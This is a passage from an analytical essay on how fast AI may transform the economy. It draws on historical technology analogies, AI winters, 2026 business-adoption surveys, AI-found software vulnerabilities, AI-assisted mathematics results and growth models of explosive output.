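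The SS *Great Eastern* shows the risk of extrapolating acceleration. Royal Navy warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early instead of 400. The ship lost money for years because there was too little demand for its enormous capacity. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

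People disagree about whether AI belongs in the same class as ships and bridges, because AI, unlike them, might design its own successors. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* presents this recursive self-improvement as the biggest difference between AI and past technology. AI Impacts replied, before finishing its historical study, that feedback loops are common but very rarely become strong enough to dominate. It said the argument from self-improvement would be stronger if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. Such models now exist, but small changes in their inputs determine whether they predict that progress will explode or level off.

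In AI Impacts' sample, the printing press is probably the closest thing to a technology that speeds up research in general. It produced no robust jump, but the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. If AI affects research in a similar way, the growth rate will likely change, which a count of jumps would miss. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that this change will be very uneven, with mathematics and computational biology speeding up far more than drug development or particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. AI Impacts' base rate for jumps is therefore most relevant to the period before AI does most of AI research.

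### AI's two funding collapses

AI funding has already collapsed twice, in periods known as AI winters. The first began with machine translation. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and more expensively than people, and agencies largely stopped funding machine translation research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Britain then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. In the United States, Congress was pressing the Defense Department to fund only research with a clear military use, and the department's research agency cut its spending on AI.

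Lighthill's main technical criticism was that AI programs worked only on small problems. Many searched through possible sequences of steps. With ten options at each step, three steps give 1,000 sequences, and ten steps give 10 billion. Faster computers could not keep up with this growth, and researchers had few general ways to avoid searching hopeless sequences.

The second collapse followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules written down by specialists. Some saved their owners a lot of money, but expert systems failed on cases the rules didn't cover, and people had to write and check more rules whenever the business changed. Many ran on expensive computers built for the AI programming language Lisp. The market for those computers collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations had become just as fast and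 much cheaper. The Defense Department's research agency cut its AI spending again, and Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

| Cause of the collapses | Is it present now? |
|---|---|
| Promises that ran far ahead of results | Yes, if developers miss their dates for automating research |
| Methods that worked only on small problems | Partly: agents do much worse in real research than on tests, but the tasks they complete keep getting longer |
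| Systems that could not learn and needed constant rewriting | Mostly no: models learn from data, though they still make mistakes on unusual cases |
| Dependence on a few funders | Yes: a few technology companies and their lenders supply most of the money |
| Few paying customers | No: demand is growing faster than the supply of chips |
| Specialised hardware that cheaper machines could replace | Partly: a cheaper kind of chip would reduce the value of existing data centres but also make AI cheaper to run |

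The strongest causes of the first AI winter are absent today, because AI now earns money and works on problems far larger than those Lighthill criticised. The second winter is a closer parallel. Expert systems also had paying customers, but their market collapsed when the cost of maintaining them became clear. Something similar could happen now if companies find that checking AI's work costs more than the work saves. The debt behind today's data centres could also make a fall in demand much more damaging than a cut in research grants.

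But a funding collapse need not stop technical progress. Ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly through the late 1980s and 1990s, and in 1986 researchers popularised the method developers still use to train neural networks. Chess programs benefited as ordinary computers got faster, which the AI industry did not have to pay for. Leading AI models now depend on a few companies' own spending, so a collapse would probably slow their progress more, even if researchers kept finding cheaper and better algorithms.

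### Electric motors and factory layout

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes the best-known case of slow adoption, the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The share reached about half around 1919 and more than three-quarters by 1929. Factory productivity did not accelerate strongly until the 1920s, about forty years after the stations opened.

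In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. To keep the shafts short, owners built factories with several floors and crowded machines around the shafts, with those needing the most power closest to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else. This saved some fuel but changed little about how people worked.

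The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order the work was done and repair one without stopping the rest. But this meant abandoning buildings and equipment that still worked, and architects and engineers first had to learn how to design such factories. Fast-growing industries electrified sooner because they were building new plants anyway. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

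David was writing about computers, which by then were common in American offices but had no visible effect on productivity statistics. He argued that this was no reason to dismiss them. American productivity growth did pick up after 1995, but only for about a decade, which partly supports the analogy.

### Steam power and British wages

The delay seems to have been even longer for steam. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) estimates that steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at about 0.4 points between 1850 and 1870.

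This delay had different causes, however. Early engines used so much coal that water power was often cheaper, and steam reached its potential only after engineers developed efficient high-pressure engines. Factory owners were mostly right to wait. Steam is therefore mainly a case of slow technical improvement, and it is weak evidence of how quickly people adopt a technology that is improving as fast as AI. It is a reason to expect a long delay with AI only if today's AI is still like Watt's engine, useful in a few places but too costly or unreliable in most.

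Even when output grows, most people may not benefit for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen called one such period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Most of the gain went to profits. Over the following sixty years, wages rose faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%.

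Allen thinks wage growth paused because the new technology increased the demand for capital. High profits paid for investment, and wages rose in step with output only after enough capital had accumulated. Other historians estimate that wages grew faster before 1840, so the length of the pause is uncertain. The recovery Allen describes happened partly because the new machines still needed workers. If AI could do almost any job, including new ones, a similar recovery would be much less certain.

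### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall before it rises. Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 units a year, then assigns ten of them to redesign its work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units. Measured productivity drops by 10% because statisticians count the ten employees' wages but not the value of the new process. When the ten return to their usual jobs, the firm makes 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, but it is only 20% higher than at the start.

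Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been about 16% higher than reported if official statistics had counted the unrecorded investment that went with computers and software. Some of the benefit of computers had therefore been there all along but was not measured.

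The J-curve explains how a useful technology can have no visible effect for years, but it can't show that AI is one. A company that wasted its employees' time on a useless project would have the same initial fall in productivity. Only a later rise in productivity would distinguish the two cases, so economists would need to check whether companies that reorganised early eventually outperform similar companies that did not.

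### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on electrification to argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so faster research does little to speed up changes in organisations and laws.

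*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that better AI cannot remove many of these limits. It gives the example of American air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Earlier computers have also automated much of what was easy to automate, so the remaining bottlenecks are often regulations or other outside constraints. In law and some other competitive fields, AI may help both sides equally and produce more work without much benefit to society.

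They expect this to remain true even if AI learns to improve itself, because a better design would not remove obstacles outside the AI system. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In September 2025 they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it. METR's findings at Anthropic a year later make that claim much less secure, although the findings concern the pace of research, not how quickly people use the results.

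Software might be adopted faster than earlier technologies because it needs no new factories, and a company can give all its employees a new model in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such quick deployment is new, but they think it removes one delay among many and has probably made adoption only slightly faster. In their view, adoption feels much faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use something new. David's history supports them, because buying a motor was also much easier than rearranging a factory around it.

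His history also gives a reason why change could be faster. Industries with many new plants electrified first, and founding a software company takes far less time and money than building a factory. Where AI-based companies can take customers from older ones, an industry could change without the older companies reorganising. This is much less likely in hospitals, schools and government, where newcomers cannot easily replace existing institutions.

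AI may also help install itself, which an electric motor could not do. Agents could connect old databases, rewrite software and train staff. Suppose reorganising an industry takes 40 years, half of it technical work and half of it waiting for new laws, contracts and habits. If AI made the technical work ten times faster, the total would fall to 22 years. To shorten it to a few years, AI would also have to reduce the waiting. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities making a similar point, that technology that speeds up its own development does not automatically speed up its own adoption.

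It might do so, for example, by becoming capable enough for companies to treat it like a new employee. Companies already know how to give work to people, so an AI that learned their procedures and took responsibility for whole assignments would require much less reorganisation than electric motors did. Narayanan and Kapoor's analogy with electricity is weakest for this kind of AI. Today's agents are not close to this in most jobs, as their failures on OpenAI's own research tasks show.

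The rapid spread of chatbots is less convincing evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and a popular chart compares this with the much slower growth of Netflix, Facebook and other services. They object that social networks become useful only after many people have joined, and that Netflix started with a small catalogue and charged for it. About a year later, ChatGPT had 200 million users. It would have had around 700 million if it had kept adding 50 million a month.

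They also distinguish access to a technology from use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan likewise notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called the pace "surprisingly slow" compared with what is possible.

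However, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to select them automatically. OpenAI changed a default setting, so hundreds of millions of people did not have to learn anything. Some apparent barriers to adoption may therefore be product problems that a developer can fix for everyone at once, whereas no one could have moved the machines in every American factory in the same way.

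### What an analogy needs in order to carry weight

A historical case is informative about AI only if we know what caused the earlier jump or delay and the same cause is present in AI. Electrification took forty years when owners had usable buildings, engineers lacked experience and power was at first expensive, but other technologies may take more or less time. A company whose computer systems, contracts and chains of approval would be costly to replace is in a similar position to those owners. An AI laboratory that uses agents to write its own software is not in that position and could change much sooner.

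Historical comparisons also have to use the same outcome. AI Impacts' data cover records, David's productivity, and Allen's wages. An argument that switches between these outcomes can make almost any prediction seem supported by history. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes how institutions eventually absorbed earlier technological upheavals, but that process may include the six decades in which British wages barely rose.

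Finally, the analogy should make a testable prediction. If new companies built around AI gain far more from it than older rivals with the same models, reorganisation would be the main obstacle, as it was with electric motors, and older companies might need many years to catch up. If new and old companies both gain little, AI itself is probably still too unreliable or expensive. Steam would then be the better comparison, and the delay could end as soon as the models improve. If older companies gain just as much as new ones within two or three years, neither comparison supports a wait of several decades.

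## What AI has changed so far in firms, jobs and science

American firms use AI more each month and spend far more on it, but few report that it has changed their profits, output or staff numbers. Outside the AI companies, the clearest acceleration is in finding security flaws in software.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

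Adoption sped up over that period. Each business answers the survey only once every twelve weeks, so an average of six surveys covers the whole sample once (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). That average rose by about 2 percentage points in the 18 weeks from late December to late April and by 3.4 points in the next 18 weeks. Some acceleration is normal early in an S-curve, but adoption also rose about 1.5 times as fast in the second period as in the first when measured in log-odds, where an ordinary S-curve would be a straight line.

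The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so this series can't be extended further back. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions". A bakery that uses a chatbot to write job adverts could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. At firms with 250 or more employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. We can't tell from the two series alone how much of that rise came from greater use of AI rather than the new wording.

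Even before the question changed, a few months of data could be misleading. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* described business adoption as flatlining, because the share of Americans working at firms that used AI had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. But Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share of firms using AI had grown 68% in the year to September, and use has risen steadily under the new question.

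The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% after the change, and the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share answering yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The new name may have confused some respondents, though nobody has shown that it did. The next survey put use at 25.0%.

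Other sources give very different levels of adoption. The table compares results from the Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Allen's note, the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), the executive survey in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

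| What the figure measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in a business function, winter 2025–26 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Individuals using generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Businesses paying for AI in data from the company Ramp, September 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
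| Firms in four countries whose executives report active use | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| Alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, August 2026 | 86% | The Tribune |

Large firms use AI more, so weighting by employees nearly doubles the Census figure. The Goldman Sachs sample consists of owners who chose to take a business course, so it does not represent small firms in general. None of these figures measures how much a firm uses AI. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and only 15% of the Goldman Sachs alumni had fully integrated it into their core operations.

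Firms have become good at predicting their own AI use six months ahead. TechInformed reports on a government working paper that compares expected with actual use. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI by the spring, and just over 21% were. In 2023, firms expected much faster growth than occurred.

### What AI companies' revenue can stand for

The revenue of leading AI developers has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the growth in their combined revenue at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised rate of about 8-fold in early 2026. These figures exclude Google's Gemini because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's.

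That acceleration could come entirely from Anthropic's growing share of the two companies' combined revenue. Todd puts OpenAI's usual growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. If OpenAI kept growing 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue would grow about fourfold a year when Anthropic had a tenth of it and almost sevenfold when Anthropic had half. Todd therefore asked whether Anthropic could keep growing as fast after catching up with OpenAI or would slow to OpenAI's rate.

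Anthropic's share-sale filing shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report of roughly $17 billion in the third quarter alone. The rise from an average of about $8 billion a quarter to $17 billion is equivalent to growing seven- or eightfold a year. Todd's figure for the first quarter was 81-fold, which he considered unsustainable because there were too few chips. Anthropic's growth has slowed a great deal since then but was still faster than OpenAI's usually is.

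Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers are paying for AI, and competition from free models probably keeps prices below what the work is worth to them. But a firm that gets nothing from AI adds as much to revenue as one that doubles its output, if both pay the same amount. Revenue can also rise because scarce chips push up prices, or fall because the same work has become cheaper.

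AI revenue can also grow much faster than AI spreads through the economy. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times as high as a year earlier, while the share of American firms using AI rose by only about two-fifths from November to October. Most of Anthropic's growth must therefore have come from existing AI users who spent more or switched from its rivals. Its sales of $17 billion a quarter equal only about 0.2% of American output.

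### More activity than finished output

Software should be among the first industries to show an effect, since AI agents are best at programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law would predict a gap of roughly that size if writing code were a little over a third of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times faster would make the whole process only about 1.3 times faster, because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. Some of the additional code may also be poor. METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates, includes a March finding that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified.

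Downloads may also lag because people have limited time to try new programs, so thousands more releases could mostly compete for the same users. In that case, faster programming would benefit the public mainly through better or cheaper software, which download counts would not measure.

Use has also grown faster than results in large companies. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share could stay flat even if gains grew at firms that already had some, because a 0.1% rise in profit counts the same as a 10% rise. The flat share still suggests that few of the newer users had profited from agents by the time of the survey.

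Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives' productivity forecast works out to less than half a per cent a year, far below what forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion predict.

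### Employment of young workers

Few firms say they have cut jobs because of AI. According to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, about two-thirds of AI-using firms in the Census data for last winter used it to support work people were already doing, and only 2% reported AI-related job cuts. Among the Goldman Sachs alumni who used AI, 6% had reduced staff because of it and 5% had added staff.

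Firms can also shrink their workforce by hiring fewer beginners, which few owners would call a job cut. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to look for this pattern. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They also compared occupations within the same firm over the same months, so a fall in sales or a rise in interest rates that affected the whole firm equally would not create a gap between them.

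The first version of the study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed. An update in August 2026 put employment of young workers in exposed jobs 19% behind that of their peers, yet its title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Both can be true because the affected group is small. If it made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall would be about 0.4% of all jobs, which would be hard to see in national employment figures.

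The study cannot randomly assign AI to occupations, so something else about the exposed jobs may explain the gap. Remote work is the most plausible candidate. Most of the highly exposed jobs are computer work, and many of them moved home during the pandemic. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so employers may have started to prefer experienced staff in the same jobs where AI is useful. Comparing occupations within a firm does not remove this problem, since a firm's programmers may work from home while its receptionists do not. When the 2025 paper left out jobs that people can do remotely, the gap remained. That weakens the remote-work explanation, though both causes may still have contributed in the jobs it left out.

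Wu found no effect of AI on recent graduates, which also counts against a large general effect on young people. But a null result for graduates as a group would not rule out the Stanford gap. If a fifth of graduates would normally enter the most exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall there would affect less than 4% of all graduates, and graduate employment would fall by even less if some of them found other work. The evidence so far suggests that AI may have reduced hiring into some entry-level jobs, but it does not show that AI has made young people in general less likely to have a job.

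### The rate of discovery

In METR's August 2026 study of public discoveries, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, had accelerated most. The table shows their counts for part of 2026 as yearly rates.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
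|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36, 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39, 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342, 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927, 11 August | 2.5 times | 1% |

AI companies paid for some of this searching, so part of the rise may reflect greater effort rather than more capable AI. Anthropic, for instance, offered up to $100 million worth of access to its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing flaws. Credits for discoveries are also an unreliable guide to AI's role, because many discoverers don't say what tools they used. The additional flaws tend to be less serious. In the first half of 2026, the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used grew by 10%, while the number disclosed grew by 45%. That gap could still narrow, because attacks often come months after a disclosure.

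Mathematics also seems to have sped up, but METR found the change harder to measure. Mathematicians submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the main public archive in July, compared with 377 in January. But this count only measures how much people are writing, and AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything important.

Old lists of unsolved problems are a better guide because their compilers chose the problems before AI could solve any. METR counts three problems on such lists as solved with AI by August 2026.

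- Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to which every polynomial map of a certain kind can be reversed. The conjecture was on Stephen Smale's 1998 list of 18 problems for the next century.
- Liam Price and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem on a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green.
- OpenAI's Astra solved half of another problem on Green's list by constructing an infinite group that mathematicians had not known to exist.

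Mathematicians had been solving just under two problems a year from Green's list. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, they solved these two and one more without credited help from AI, which makes three if the half counts as a whole. At the old rate, a period of that length would produce three or more solutions by chance about one time in nine. The result is suggestive, but METR is right to call the evidence weak.

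Algorithmic discoveries showed no comparable acceleration. METR suggests that AI companies may be keeping them secret, because a more efficient way to train models is worth more if rivals don't have it. If so, a public record of discoveries would miss the ones that matter most for AI self-improvement.

### Which mathematical results are verified

A mathematical result can be correct long before other mathematicians confirm it. The Jacobian counterexample is one of the easiest kinds of result to check, because anyone can put its explicit formulas into algebra software, and METR lists it as resolved. The two results from Green's list were less settled, because Green had not yet marked either as solved when METR published its count.

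OpenAI has since made much larger claims. In September it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. They include a result on where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem.

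OpenAI's publication of these results is not independent verification. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. Outsiders can rerun those checks, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and those results remain claims until specialists have read them. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, waits at least two years after a solution appears in a journal, so it could not officially recognise a Navier–Stokes solution from 2026 before late 2028.

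If even a modest share of the 722 prove correct, mathematics will have sped up far more than METR's August count suggests. Checking could then become the slowest step, as it may already be in software.

### Why these data trail capability

AI has had its earliest effects where one person with a good model can finish the whole job. Someone who uses AI to find a flaw in cURL can report it the same day. A company first has to reorganise, as factories did around electric motors, and the results then take time to show up in its accounts. Employment may change even later, since firms that need fewer people often wait for staff to leave.

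Research adds a further delay because it covers past years. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years, and agents couldn't do much for most of that period. The best model in August 2025 had a time horizon of about two hours, compared with about 40 hours for the best model in November 2026. The profit and payroll figures also combine firms that adopted the latest agents early with firms that still use chatbots from a year or two ago.

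Small effects in 2026 should therefore be expected whether AI transforms most work in the 2030s or never does. They are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by now. The executives' forecast of a 1.4% productivity gain over three years is a more useful test. If AI raises productivity at their firms by much more than that, disruption will have started to catch up with capability.

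## Economic growth over fifty years and more

A productivity gain of 1.4% over three years would barely show in national statistics, but over fifty years, small differences in the yearly growth rate lead to very different economies.

| Yearly growth | Output after 10 years | Output after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 3% | 1.3 times | 4.4 times |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 117 times |
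| 30% | 14 times | About 500,000 times |
| 30% for ten years, then 2% | 14 times | 30 times |

Economists who study AI often call growth "explosive" if world output rises by more than 30% in a year, about ten times the recent rate. A single such year meets the definition, so a forecast of explosive growth does not necessarily imply the 500,000-fold rise that fifty years of 30% growth would produce.

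### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Growth has sped up over most of human history. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within decades.

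In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to 1,000 to 2,000 years of population figures, and it reached infinity in 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed that growth accelerated because more people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. He found that over most of the past million years, population grew faster the larger it was. He also found that five isolated regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. But Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain part of the ranking. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds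 that output rose roughly with the square of population until 1973, as one would expect if larger populations also made each person more productive.

In 2000, Robin Hanson, another economist, extended the record from population to output and described a different pattern of growth. In his account, the economy has passed through a few exponential growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each much faster than the one before. Growth stays near one rate for a long time and then shifts to a higher one, and another shift could follow the industrial mode.

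Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a single curve to world output from 10,000 BC, when he put it at $1.6 billion, to 2019, when he put it at $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise as the economy gets larger, while random shocks represent events such as the Black Death. Most of the real figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. When he continued the simulations from 2019, output reached infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. A newer version of the study, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), has the same median.

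Chance has a large effect on the dates in this model. In simulations that begin in 10,000 BC, the median explosion date is 1527, but one simulation exploded by 3000 BC and others had not exploded by AD 5000.

### Why growth accelerated and then steadied

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a tool. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can double its output by building a copy of every factory from the same designs. If the designs have also improved, output more than doubles.

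Roodman illustrates this with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology. In each generation, every stock that receives investment grows by the economy's output at the start of that generation. The table extends his example by one generation and compares it with an economy that never improves its technology.

| Generation | Output with fixed technology | Output with investment in technology |
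|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,764 |

Output doubles every generation with fixed technology, but grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold with investment in technology. Real research has diminishing returns, but the growth rate can still rise if output, and with it investment in research, grows fast enough.

In the real economy, the loop depended on people having more children when output rose. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so more food meant a larger population. From about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as incomes rose, which demographers call the demographic transition. Extra output then raised income per person instead of population. The number of researchers kept growing, but ideas kept getting harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Income per person in the leading economies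 has grown at about 2% a year since.

Growth might instead have stopped accelerating because research became much harder in the twentieth century. Davidson found this explanation less convincing. In several growth models, output would have continued to accelerate despite the harder research if families had kept having more children as they grew richer. The same models imply that growth will slow this century as population growth slows, and Davidson expects this slowdown unless AI prevents it.

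### How AI workers could restart the loop

A richer economy could build more AI workers, even though its people do not automatically have more children. If AI could replace people in both production and research, more output would again lead to more workers and more ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the condition for this. They write output as

Y = A × K^β

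where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If doubling K doubles output, β is 1. It is lower if land or another fixed input holds production back. Growth accelerates if r + β is above 1, where r is the returns to research. For the American economy as a whole, they take r to be about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68. In other words, the loop works as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by more than about 60%. This condition is much easier to meet than the requirement that r exceed 1 for AI research on fixed hardware, because here the economy also builds more chips and robots.

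Output could even grow explosively without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an economy investing 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year if an AI worker as productive as an average American cost no more than about $15,000. They estimate that hardware as powerful as a human brain also cost about $15,000, but matching the brain might take ten times as much computing power as they assumed, in which case explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices. They also estimate that hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years, which would make them fall tenfold in just over eight years. The hardware estimate leaves out the cost of robots, so it applies better to office work than to building houses.

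### Objections to the historical argument

The oldest figures are mostly guesses. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BC is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard figure for subsistence income. His next data point comes 5,000 years later. The early output figures are therefore little more than population expressed in dollars, and they add hardly any evidence to Kremer's population data.

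With so few points, a smooth curve can also fit a history that consisted of a few separate growth modes. Roodman tested for this by fitting his model to the data up to 1700 and simulating the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. It was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, even though he had added the intervening data each time. These three high results suggest that the industrial revolution was a break with the past, as Hanson's account implies. If so, we can't use the curve to predict whether or when another break will come.

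Since 1990 the errors have gone the other way, with growth slower and steadier than the model predicts. This fits the long record of the United States, where growth stayed steady through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. That record is far more reliable than any estimate of ancient output.

Steady growth is nevertheless hard to explain in theory. Many growth models produce a constant rate only if one of their parameters has an exact value, and growth explodes or dies away if it is slightly off. Roodman concludes that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. Two centuries of relatively steady growth could therefore be a pause in acceleration or a transition to slower growth.

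The steady record is strong evidence that growth will not explode by itself, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines can replace workers. Similarly, Davidson would not trust the historical curves unless AI makes labour something the economy can once again produce. Roodman's date of 2047 has little value as a forecast, because the data he used contain nothing about when AI will be able to do people's work.

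A growth curve that heads for infinity doesn't have to end in lasting abundance, either. When Roodman added natural resources that economic activity could deplete, his simulated economy took off about a thousand years sooner and then collapsed.

### When automation makes growth steady or explosive

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model the economy as a large set of tasks that people or machines perform. Automating a fixed set of tasks gives growth only a temporary boost. To keep growth higher, machines have to take over a constant share of the remaining tasks every year. If that share is 10%, machines do 10% of all tasks after one year, 19% after two and 27% after three. Growth can become explosive if machines eventually do every task, including research.

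Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a similar model to American data. They estimate that machines performed 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, or about 1.7% a year. In their model, this adds

1.7% / (1 − σ)

to yearly growth, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With their value of 0.3, automation contributes about 2.4 percentage points a year. Decades of automation at a regular pace are therefore compatible with steady growth. By the same rule, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year.

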